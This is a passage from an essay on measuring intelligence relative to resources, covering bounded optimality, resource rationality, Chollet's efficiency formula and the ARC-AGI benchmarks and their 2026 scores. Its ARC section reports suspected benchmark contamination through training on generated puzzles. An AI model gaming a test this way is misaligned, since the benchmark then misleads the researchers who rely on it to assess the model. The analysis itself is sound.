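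Physics sets a natural scale for both. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature corresponds to about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. Present computers are many orders of magnitude less efficient. The limit applies only if an agent keeps reusing its memory and we count the energy used to clear it. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that an agent given blank memory could copy information into it while releasing as little heat as we like, if it worked slowly enough. Its ratio would then have no upper limit, because somebody else would have spent the energy to clear the memory, just as somebody else sorted A's directory.

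One worked example compares two language models with 410 million and 1 billion adjustable weights. The larger model predicts text better, which saves about 0.45 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), or 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per extra joule. This score depends on how many tokens are chosen for the comparison, and with two billion it would be about 0.2 for the same models.

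Takahashi and Hayashi accept that their numbers depend on such conventions and offer "a reproducible efficiency report rather than a universal intelligence score". Anyone publishing a ratio should state which energy use it includes, how long the test lasted, how quickly the agent worked, and how much energy the agent would have used doing nothing. Takahashi and Hayashi also say that their measure of control describes what an agent's body makes possible, whether or not the agent uses it well. A clumsy robot and a skilled one with the same body would therefore score the same on it.

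For control, they recommend reporting the whole curve of bits against energy, along with its slope, because a ratio can become unreliable when the energy spent is close to zero. Hanson made a similar recommendation 18 years earlier.

### When division is appropriate

A ratio is useful when the results of separate agents can be added together. A company with a million easy questions and a limited supply of electricity should want the most correct answers per joule, because two phones can answer twice as many questions as one. But a thousand phones that perform at a second-grade level may not solve a single third-grade problem. Combining agents can sometimes help. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of their small models got it right, the success rate was 88.7%, compared with about 71% for the best model alone. The higher figure assumes a perfect method for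 choosing which model to ask.

If two agents use the same amount of resources, dividing their success by that amount does not change their order. If they achieve the same result, the ratio ranks them by how few resources they use. Division matters most when one agent achieves more and also uses more. In that case, treating a higher ratio as a sign of greater intelligence assumes that the agent using fewer resources could maintain its ratio with more, which can only be tested by giving it more.

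## Making the best use of limited resources

We can compare each agent with the best performance its own equipment allows, instead of dividing success by resources to compare agents with one another. By this measure, the tape reader C ranked equal to A. Computer scientists have defined this idea exactly, and psychologists have used it to explain why people think as they do.

### The best program for a given machine

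In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) looked for a standard of rationality that a real machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. Finding that action takes time, so real agents can do it only in very simple environments. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually reach the answer that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10^50 times too long to move. Another standard requires the agent to do the most useful calculations before each decision, but identifying them may be harder than making the decision.

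Russell and Subramanian therefore apply their standard to programs instead of actions. They treat an agent as a machine with a program running on it, and call the agent bounded-optimal if its program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, with its particular speed and memory, and L_M is the set of all programs it can run. E is the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average score program l gets when run on machine M in these environments, weighted by their probabilities. "Argmax" means the program with the highest average. The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because the environment keeps changing while the machine computes, so a slow program already scores badly wherever delay does harm.

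A bounded-optimal agent only has to be the best that its machine can run, whereas AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computation, has to be the best of all possible agents. Some program always meets the bounded standard, but finding it is much harder than knowing it exists. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold any of 2^67,108,864 programs. At least one of them would get the best expected results under tournament rules, but nobody knows which.

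Russell and Subramanian could prove which program was best only for very simple machines. One of their examples has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points. When the deadline arrives, the machine uses the best answer it has. If the deadline is always at 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second procedure alone. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, that program finishes only 30% of the time and averages 0.21 points. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one averages 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

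They also simulated a machine that reads postcodes and must sort each letter before the next arrives. At the arrival rate that suited the machine best, the optimal sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure. Both ran on the same machine, so the whole gain came from a better program.

### Allowing for extra speed

The strict standard is often too demanding to be useful. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, prefers bounded optimality to the other standards but reports that it is difficult to achieve in practice. Russell and Subramanian's weaker version ignores differences that a faster machine could make up. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some fixed number k for which

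V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E)

for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold. Here n is the complexity of the environment, V\* is the lowest value a program obtains in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times as fast. The definition also has a version for memory, in which kM has k times as much.

For example, suppose a searcher always checks the entry a third of the way through the remaining names, instead of the middle one. In the worst case it needs about 35 looks to find a name among 1,000,000, while A needs 20. Doubling its speed would make up the difference for a directory of any size, so its method passes. Reading from the top does not pass, because no fixed k is enough. To match halving, a reader would need about 33 million times the speed for a billion entries and 25 billion times for a trillion.

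This version comes closer to judging a method separately from the machine's speed, but it ignores differences that matter in practice. Someone who thinks half as fast as a rival may lose every timed chess game, although a factor of two makes no difference to the definition. Russell and Subramanian say they would be content with an asymptotically optimal program unless k were enormous.

They also show that extra speed can substitute for knowing the deadline. A program that doesn't know its deadline can prepare for a short one, then for one twice as long, and so on. In the example with three procedures, if this program runs on a machine four times as fast, it has the 0.7-point answer after 2.75 seconds, when the best program on the original machine has only the 0.2-point answer.

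### Subtracting the cost of thinking

The cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. They suppose that a brain can carry out certain basic operations, such as counting and recalling, at certain speeds. The best method for a decision is then the one, among those the brain can carry out, with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of using it. The philosopher Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes this as

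V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where π is the agent's program, U is how well it performs and C is what it costs to run. The cost is usually an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else the agent could have done with the same time, energy or memory.

Subtracting the value of the time used from the score can rank agents differently from dividing the score by the time. The careful game player described earlier earns 0.8 points in 10 seconds, while the random player earns 0.01 points in a thousandth of a second. The random player has a far better ratio, but if a second is worth 0.02 points, subtracting leaves the careful player with 0.6 points and the random player with just under 0.01. The ranking still depends on how much a second is worth, and it reverses above about 0.08 points.

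Resource-rational analysis has five steps. Researchers describe a problem that some part of the mind has to solve, then propose which methods the mind could use and how much time and effort each would take. They calculate which method is best, compare its predictions with people's behaviour, and revise their assumptions if the two don't match. One of Lieder and Griffiths's examples is a person who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If the second is sure to pay between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five, because looking takes effort, even though one of them might be better.

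Finding the best way to think about a problem seems to require more thinking than solving the problem. An agent that had to do this before every decision would face a regress like the one Ryle described, in which each intelligent act needs an earlier one. Icard answers that the agent doesn't have to find the best method itself, because the theorist assesses its methods from outside. The best method may be not to deliberate at all. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people already have good methods for most decisions through evolution, development and learning. But Icard also describes an argument that finding the best method may be too hard for evolution as well, so people may not have it.

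The book *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) presents the approach as a way to understand behaviour that seems irrational and to derive new models of human thought.

### How many samples to draw

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculated how long it is worth thinking before choosing between two options. Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. She can use past experience to imagine one way the traffic might be, and note which route would be quicker. Each imagined case is a sample. She can draw several samples and then take the route that was quicker most often.

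Let p be the probability that the more promising route turns out to be quicker, and q the probability that most of her samples favour it. She chooses correctly with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). With one sample, q equals p, so if p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, she is right two-thirds of the time on average. Unlimited samples would raise this only to three-quarters, because traffic is unpredictable.

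Now suppose that carrying out each decision takes 10 seconds, each sample takes 1 second, and a new decision is always waiting. Vul and colleagues' formula gives these results for an hour:

| Samples per decision | Share of decisions right | Decisions per hour | Right decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 327 | 218 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 277 | 194 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 240 | 171 |

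One sample per decision is best, because two more would make each decision only slightly more accurate and the time is better spent on further decisions. By the same formula, drawing three samples beats drawing one only if acting takes more than 39 times as long as drawing a sample.

If acting takes no longer than drawing a sample, guessing is best. Suppose each takes one second. In 100 seconds, a guesser can make 100 decisions and get about 50 right, while someone who draws one sample before each decision can make only 50 and get about 33 right. The formula implies that the first sample is worthwhile only when acting takes more than three times as long as sampling, although Vul and colleagues put the threshold at twice as long.

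The guesser behaves like the hyperactive players who exploited the ratio of points to time. Guessing is the best policy here because right answers add up, wrong ones carry no penalty and there is always another decision to make. The best policy changes if any of these assumptions changes. If each wrong decision cancels a right one, drawing three samples per decision gives a net score of 111 in the case shown in the table, compared with 109 for drawing one. Someone with a single decision to make and an hour to spare should draw many more samples.

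Vul and colleagues use this calculation to explain why people may base their judgements on very few samples. When people estimate the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to the best prediction from real baking times. But individual answers vary about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. Critics had argued that people who use so few samples are not reasoning by probability. The calculation shows that using few samples can be sensible, but whether it was sensible for these people depends on how long each sample took them and what else they could have done with the time.

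### Two perfect searchers

Agent A is bounded-optimal, because halving is the best search method for its equipment. Whether B is bounded-optimal depends on what else its equipment can do, even if its method, speed and results stay the same. If B can jump around the list, it should be halving too, and reading every entry wastes nearly all its speed. But if B, like C, reads from a tape that only runs forwards, reading every entry is the best it can do, so B is also bounded-optimal.

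We can treat the tape as part of B or as part of its surroundings. The value V depends on the program, machine and environment together, so moving a fixed limit from the machine to the environment doesn't change V. Lieder and Griffiths quote Simon's remark that what we call the environment may lie partly "within the skin of the biological organism". We only need to distinguish the program, which could have been different, from everything that we hold fixed.

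This boundary is hard to draw when an agent lacks knowledge. Suppose B can jump around a sorted list but has never learned that it can search the list by halving it. B falls short of Russell and Subramanian's definition because its machine could run the halving program. Lieder and Griffiths also define a looser standard, which considers only what the agent could have learned from evolution and from its own and others' experience. B might meet this standard even though it fails the first.

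The standard can also require different behaviour from agents with different means. Suppose a second driver draws a sample in a tenth of a second. She should draw five samples per decision, which would give her about 245 right decisions an hour. The first driver should draw one, which would give her 218. If she drew five like the second driver, she would get only 171. When each driver draws the number that is best for her, both make perfect use of their own minds, but the second makes more decisions and gets a larger share of them right.

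### Rationality or intelligence

Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality a "machine-dependent standard of rationality", but there is a good argument that it is not a standard of intelligence. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off may be running the best program its few parts allow, while human beings are almost certainly not running the best program their brains allow. If intelligence meant coming close to one's own optimum, the thermostat would be more intelligent than any person.

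Better equipment can also make an agent look worse. Suppose someone replaces C's tape with a list that C can read in any order, but C keeps reading from the top. It finds names as fast as before, but now takes 50,000 times as long as it could. C used its resources perfectly before and now uses them very badly, although its thinking hasn't changed. Conversely, a person who lost most of their memory in an accident might learn to make perfect use of what remained, but few people would say that the accident had made them more intelligent.

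The best reply is that bounded optimality also lets us measure how far an agent falls short. The value V is on the same scale for all agents that face the same environments, so we can report both the value each agent's program obtains and the best value its machine allows. The gap between them shows how much the agent loses by using a poor method. If the faster driver drew only one sample per decision, she would get about 238 decisions an hour right out of a possible 245, while the slower driver gets 218 out of a possible 218.

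Russell and Subramanian also say that AI is the study of bounded optimality, particularly for complex environments and reasonably powerful machines. Restricting intelligence to such cases could exclude the thermostat.

The reply shows that bounded optimality can contribute to an account of intelligence. But the theory doesn't rank the lazy driver against the slower one. The lazy driver achieves more but also wastes more, and the theory gives no way to weigh achievement against waste. We also rarely know the best value that a brain allows. Icard describes judgments of bounded optimality as conditional, in that they identify the best an agent can do given its goals and limits, whereas a ranking of intelligence would need to compare agents whose limits differ.

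### Limits as part of intelligence

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite capacity, has to respond in real time, and may meet facts and tasks nobody prepared it for. It adapts by using past experience to deal with new situations and by dividing its limited resources among competing demands.

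This differs from bounded optimality because it doesn't require a best program. To identify a best program, Russell and Subramanian have to know which environments an agent may face and how probable each is. In the situation Wang describes, the agent doesn't have that information, and its designer may not either.

None of the three directory searchers shows intelligence on Wang's definition, because each already has a method sufficient for the task and only has to carry it out. The definition excludes the thermostat for the same reason, without a separate rule about complex environments. An agent that started with no method, noticed that the names were in order and began to skip ahead would show some intelligence.

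Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin object that success at tasks must count for more than Wang allows. Suppose two programs with the same small memory learn an unfamiliar game. Both keep changing how they play in response to experience, but after 1,000 games one wins most of the time and the other still loses. Both are adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, yet most people would call the winner more intelligent.

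Wang could reply that the losing program adapts less well. But we then need a way to measure how well a program adapts, and the obvious one is how much its results improve. Wang has some reason to be cautious about results, since a sensible agent can fail when the future doesn't resemble the past, like the player who said yes in the thirteenth round. That is a reason to average success over many tasks, as Legg and Hutter do, not to ignore it. Crosby and Shevlin's objection is therefore strong when we compare two agents, even if Wang is right that only agents with limits need intelligence.

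### Can a suitable limit excuse anything?

If we judge agents by what their limits allow, we can make almost any failing look rational by assuming the right limit. B counts as a perfect searcher if we assume that it reads from a tape. Someone who keeps forgetting appointments counts as perfectly rational if we assume that remembering them would take enough effort. The last step of resource-rational analysis makes this easy, because researchers who find a mismatch between the model and people's behaviour can change the limits they assumed and try again.

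In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, the philosopher Matteo Colombo asks what would count as an error under their approach. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may have to use rough rules even to choose which rules to use, and so won't match the optimum exactly. Colombo replies that we can't call people irrational until we know how close to the optimum they have to come. Lieder and Griffiths say they are offering a method for building models, not a new standard for judging people. But Colombo points out that they also describe resource rationality as "a more realistic normative standard".

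The charge is much weaker when researchers have independent evidence of the limit. To find out whether B reads from a tape, we can ask it for the 500,000th entry. It will need 5 units of time to get there on a tape, but it will answer almost at once if it can jump straight to the entry. Tests on people are less simple, since an apparent limit can change with practice. SF's span of 7 digits looked like a fixed limit of his memory until 230 hours of practice raised it to 79.

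Researchers can also try to remove the limit and see whether the failure disappears. In another commentary, the psychologists Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin discuss children's ability to combine what they see with what they have learned to expect. Many studies had found that children younger than 8 to 12 do this poorly, which suggested that they lacked the necessary method. Bejjanki and Aslin report that 6- and 7-year-olds do it as well as adults when the task is simpler. The younger children apparently had the method but lacked the attention and control that harder versions of the task require.

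Another safeguard is to give a resource the same value throughout. Icard explains that researchers often estimate from data how much a unit of some resource is worth to a person. Because this value has to be the same for every method the person might use, researchers cannot choose a new one to excuse each mistake. For example, suppose we explain why a driver draws one sample before a 10-second action by assuming that each sample takes her 1 second. We must then predict that she will draw three before a 60-second action. If she still draws one, that is evidence against the explanation.

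Resource-rational analysis can also show that people use their limited resources less well than they could, so it does not imply that everything they do is optimal. In experiments where people judge which way most of a set of moving dots are going, they can earn more by deciding faster, even though they make more mistakes. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence before deciding than is optimal under the model.

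### Language models and harder puzzles

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, February 2026) extends the idea to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. It tests whether these models use thinking sparingly without any training that rewards them for it. Each model received a list of variables, each either 0 or 1, and a record of trials showing the variables' values and the outcome. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a rule the model knew, such as "the outcome is 1 only if both are 1", and the model had to find that pair.

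A model has two natural methods. It can take one pair at a time and check it against all the trials, which requires little memory. Or it can take one trial at a time and cross off every pair that the trial rules out, which requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs. With 3 variables there are only 3 pairs, but with 16 there are 120.

Hu and colleagues created 3,000 puzzles and tested two DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. Another language model read their written reasoning and classified the method used. With few variables, the models mostly checked pairs one by one. As the number of variables grew, they increasingly crossed off pairs trial by trial. They used this second method slightly less often when there were more trials.

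The exceptions were XOR, a rule that makes the outcome 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1, and its opposite, XNOR. On these puzzles the DeepSeek models shifted less towards crossing off pairs than they did on the others, and the Qwen models hardly shifted at all. Hu and colleagues explain that an XOR trial rules out few possibilities, so it is not worth keeping track of them. They regard the whole pattern as compelling evidence that resource rationality emerges by itself when models reason at length.

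The models seem to change their method as the puzzles get larger, but this does not show that they are resource-rational, which would require choosing the method with the best balance of success and computation. Hu and colleagues neither assign a weight to computation nor calculate which method is best for any puzzle. Puzzle size and the number of trials also predict the choice of method only weakly, with a score of 0.16 on a measure where 1 would be a perfect fit. Misclassification may explain some of this weakness, since the judging model agreed with human labels on only 86 of 100 test cases.

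The explanation for XOR is also doubtful. Suppose there are 10 variables, and in one trial 5 of them are 1. If the rule is AND (both variables must be 1), a positive outcome leaves 10 of the 45 possible pairs and a negative one leaves 35. If the rule is XOR, a positive outcome leaves 25 and a negative one leaves 20. If every pair is equally likely to be the right one, the trial leaves about 29 pairs on average with AND and about 23 with XOR, so XOR rules out more. The advantage of AND may be simpler record-keeping, since a positive outcome lets the model cross off 5 variables, while a single XOR trial never eliminates one.

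A difference in record-keeping could still make the models' choices an efficient use of resources, but we would be adding this assumption about resource use after seeing the results. The two families of models also behaved differently on XOR, and we could excuse both by assuming that their resource needs differ. Hu and colleagues mention a rival explanation for the long reasoning on harder puzzles. The models may have trouble keeping track of intermediate results and write more to compensate.

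A better test would instruct each model to solve the same puzzles by each method, and record how often it succeeded and how much it wrote. With a fixed penalty for each word, researchers could work out which method was better for each puzzle and see whether the model used it when free to choose.

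## Intelligence as learning from little

Most of the accounts so far are based on what an agent can already do, and some also allow for the computation it uses. They give less weight to how much teaching the agent needed first. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* makes this central by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill an agent gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. If two chess players are equally good and started with equally little knowledge, the one who needed fewer hours of study is more intelligent by this definition.

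### Buying skill

Chollet argues that skill at a task does not measure intelligence because a machine's developers can give it as much skill as they like. One way is to put the knowledge in by hand. For example, an engineer can solve an IQ test puzzle and write a program that gives the answer. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

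The other way is to supply more training data. A program could store every situation it has met, together with the right response, and handle a new situation by copying the response from the most similar stored one. With enough examples, this program could play any video game well, but more examples would never make it better at handling a situation unlike any it has stored.

Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it within a few days.

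We can usually infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing how to play and the person must have used some general ability to learn. That inference fails for a machine if its makers supplied the skill. The argument shows that skill is poor evidence of intelligence when we don't know where the skill came from. It gives weaker support to the claim that skill is no part of intelligence, because a chess program, unlike a proof on paper, can respond to positions its programmers never saw, and find good moves in them.

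### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from what it learns. The learner trains on examples of a task and produces a program, which then has to handle new situations without further help. The learner's intelligence over a set of tasks is

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here P stands for priors, E for experience and GD for generalisation difficulty. C is one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. θ is the level of skill required, and ω is the value we place on reaching it.

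P, E and GD are each a number of bits divided by the length of the shortest program that would perform the task well enough, which we can call the target program. The bits measure the length of the shortest description, a length that Legg and Hutter call K.

Priors (P) are the share of the target program that the learner's starting state already supplies. If H(S) is the length of the target program, and H(S | L) is the length of what must still be added given the starting state L, then P = (H(S) − H(S | L)) ÷ H(S). Knowledge unrelated to the task has almost no effect on P.

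Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training. At each step we measure how much the latest data could reduce what the learner still lacks, then add up these amounts and divide by H(S). A repeated example counts in full unless the learner has already absorbed it, in which case it adds nothing.

Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the target program that is still missing when we have the learner's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. Suppose the learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The simplest fitting rule might be "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest known point succeeds. When the simplest rule is good enough, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the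 learner's score.

The sum includes only courses of training that bring the learner up to the required skill, so a learner that reaches it four times out of five loses a fifth of its score. The values ω are openly subjective. Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity to cover every possible agent, but Chollet recommends weighting tasks by their importance to people. He thinks human intelligence is specialised. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules at finding the longest route.

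### Three learners

Suppose the target program for a task is 1,000 bits long, and we set both ω and θ to 1. A quick learner and a slow learner each start with 200 of these bits. The other 800 are in 40 training examples of 20 bits each. The trainer shows every example three times. The quick learner learns each one at the first showing and the slow learner only at the third, so the slow learner needs three times as much experience. The simplest program that fits the examples leaves out half of the target program, which makes GD 0.5 for both. A third learner, the prepared one, has 900 of the 1,000 bits built in and gets the rest from a few examples.

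| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Prepared learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

All three learners end up equally skilled. The slow learner scores less than half as much as the quick one because it needed more experience. The prepared learner scores a tenth as much as the quick one, even though its priors and experience also add up to 1.0, because its makers left it very little to work out.

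The formula is a ratio, and a ratio can give a high score to an agent that hardly tries. Chollet avoids this by fixing the level of skill that agents must reach, so a learner gains nothing by stopping early. He recommends comparing only agents that can learn the same tasks to the same level from similar priors. The most intelligent of these is the one that needs the least experience.

The choice of level can still decide the ranking. Chen describes a student who learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90% of a subject, and another who starts slowly but is faster from there on. Suppose the first reaches 90% after 10 lessons and 95% after 40, while the second reaches 90% after 20 lessons and 95% after 25. The first is more efficient if we measure at 90%, but the second is more efficient if we measure at 95%. Chen is right that someone has to choose where to stop counting. But E is a total,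 so the rate of learning may vary, and Chen is wrong to conclude that the definition assumes a constant rate.

Chen also objects that children learn better than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Counting an adult's extra knowledge as priors would lower the adult's score further. But children are not better at learning everything. A six-year-old may pick up the accent of a new language faster than her parents and still learn accountancy much more slowly, so whether children score higher than adults depends on how much weight each task gets.

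### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes knowledge and data but not computation, time, energy or risk. Chollet discusses these separately as kinds of efficiency that others could add to the definition, perhaps as penalties. He left them out because he thought information was the most useful measure for AI research at the time. He also notes that a learner that needs less information often saves energy and avoids risk.

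Chen reads the definition as assuming unlimited data, computing resources and time. This is wrong about data, since experience is in the denominator and Chollet mentions unlimited data only as a way to cheat. Chen is closer to right about computation. The definition doesn't assume unlimited computation, but a learner that had it wouldn't score lower for using it.

An agent can therefore learn from little data by using a lot of computation. Suppose a learner has to find a rule that can be written as a 40-bit program, using examples that each come with a yes-or-no answer. One learner tests all 1.1 trillion or so 40-bit programs. Each example rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong programs, so 50 examples are almost certainly enough, but the learner has to make about 2.2 trillion checks. A second learner adjusts its settings slightly after each example. It needs 100,000 examples and 1,000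 steps for each, or 100 million steps. The first learner is cheaper if obtaining an example costs more than running about 22 million steps, which is likely for a patient in a clinical trial but not for a photograph from the internet.

The same choice affects how we rank real systems on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the puzzles Chollet designed to go with his definition. The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, solved 24% of the private puzzles with a model of 4 billion adjustable weights, trained partly on artificially generated puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time, which cost $0.000035. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained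 a small neural network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the first version's public puzzles and 7% of the second version's.

The competition winner solved the largest share of the second version's puzzles, although the private and public sets are not strictly comparable. Case and Danger's program is the cheapest to run, but it has built-in pattern-matchers for objects and shapes, so it starts with more prior knowledge. Vakde's network had little built-in knowledge and little data, and did worst on the harder puzzles.

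### From puzzles to unfamiliar games

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it depends on K. Chollet instead designed his original test to try to hold priors and experience fixed. Each ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They use no language, and every puzzle has a different rule.

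Even so, developers found a way to build skill at them through large amounts of training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains that a model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The Foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by ARC's own numbering, which the prompt had not mentioned.

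The Foundation's third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells it what these do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones.

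The paper lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent agent should use sparingly, then combines them all into one number, the actions a player needs in a game it hasn't played before. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h ÷ a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. An agent that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with the fifth weighted five times as much as the first. Suppose an agent finishes the first three of five levels, matching the person on the first and third but taking twice as many actions on the second. It scores (1 + 0.5 + 3) ÷ 15, or 30%, for the game.

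To set the human baseline, the Foundation paid members of the public to play at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, or the higher of the middle two numbers if there was an even number of finishers. The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. People who failed a level don't affect its baseline, so an average person would probably score well below 100%.

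### The scores

When the test came out, the best of four leading models scored 0.5% and the worst 0.1%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the record on the private games had risen to 7.78% by July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. The last three rows of this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

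| Model | Standard software | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

By the test's standard, the best systems now learn these games at least as efficiently as people do. To apply Chollet's formula, we would also need to know how much relevant knowledge they started with, which the action count doesn't measure.

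The gap between the last two columns comes mostly from memory, which the action count also leaves out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6, which scored three times as high once it could retain its reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Human players normally remember their reasoning, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. The standard software is better for comparing models, because it gives them all the same aids.

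### Thinking between moves

An agent may think for as long as it likes between actions without lowering its score, because the paper explicitly excludes reasoning steps and tool use from the count. Zeng and colleagues exploit this with software that has a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. Their system scored about 99% on the public games. When one model did badly on a game, a second model played it from the beginning and they kept the higher score, so the actions in the weaker attempt weren't counted.

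The best reply is that thought can't replace observation. An agent that doesn't know what a key does has to press it to find out, no matter how fast its processor is. Counting actions therefore measures how much an agent learns from each observation. For the same reason, A came out ahead in the directory search when we counted looks.

This reply justifies the test as a measure of how efficiently an agent uses data and, to some extent, how well it limits risk, since fewer moves mean fewer chances to lose. It doesn't show that the number also covers time and computation. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people, but its run with the adapter cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. The human testers received between $115 and $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved. That is around $20 a game, so the model cost about 17 times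 as much.

More reasoning can cost less overall. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, using the standard software, scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. The maximum setting cost less because the model needed far fewer moves, even though it reasoned more about each one.

### One number or several

Agents that use the same number of actions can also differ in other ways. One might take 30 actions to find out how a game works and 10 to win it, while another takes 5 to find out and 35 to win. Both use 40 actions, but the first is better at planning and the second at exploring. The paper partly accounts for this by estimating how many actions a player who already understood the game would need and attributing the rest to learning, but the published score doesn't separate the two.

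Because the score leaves out computation, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Leaderboard* plots each system's performance against its cost per task in dollars. Dollars are a rough measure of computation, since they also reflect what a company chooses to charge, but the plot at least shows when a small gain in performance came at a much higher cost.

The Foundation also runs a competition that limits computation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for the games, using one graphics processor for nine hours without internet access. Its agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out. With equal hardware and time, an entrant can't win by buying more computation during the test, although it can still spend more on training beforehand.

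### Knowledge from evolution

People start with knowledge that evolution gave them, and nobody can say exactly how much. If we underestimate it, we will overestimate how efficiently people learn. Chollet replies that evolution can pass on only a little information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. Other primates share much of this knowledge. He concludes that what people know at birth can probably be listed in a test's description, and that a machine can start with the same knowledge.

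This is plausible for facts about objects and numbers, but people also inherit ways of learning. Chollet doesn't want to subtract these, because he thinks they are what intelligence consists of. He admits that the boundary between prior knowledge and intelligence is partly a matter of choice, and that the human talent for navigation could count as either. The formula has no such boundary, because P covers the learner's whole starting state, including its method of learning. Taken literally, the formula would count some of a person's intelligence as prior knowledge and lower their score for it.

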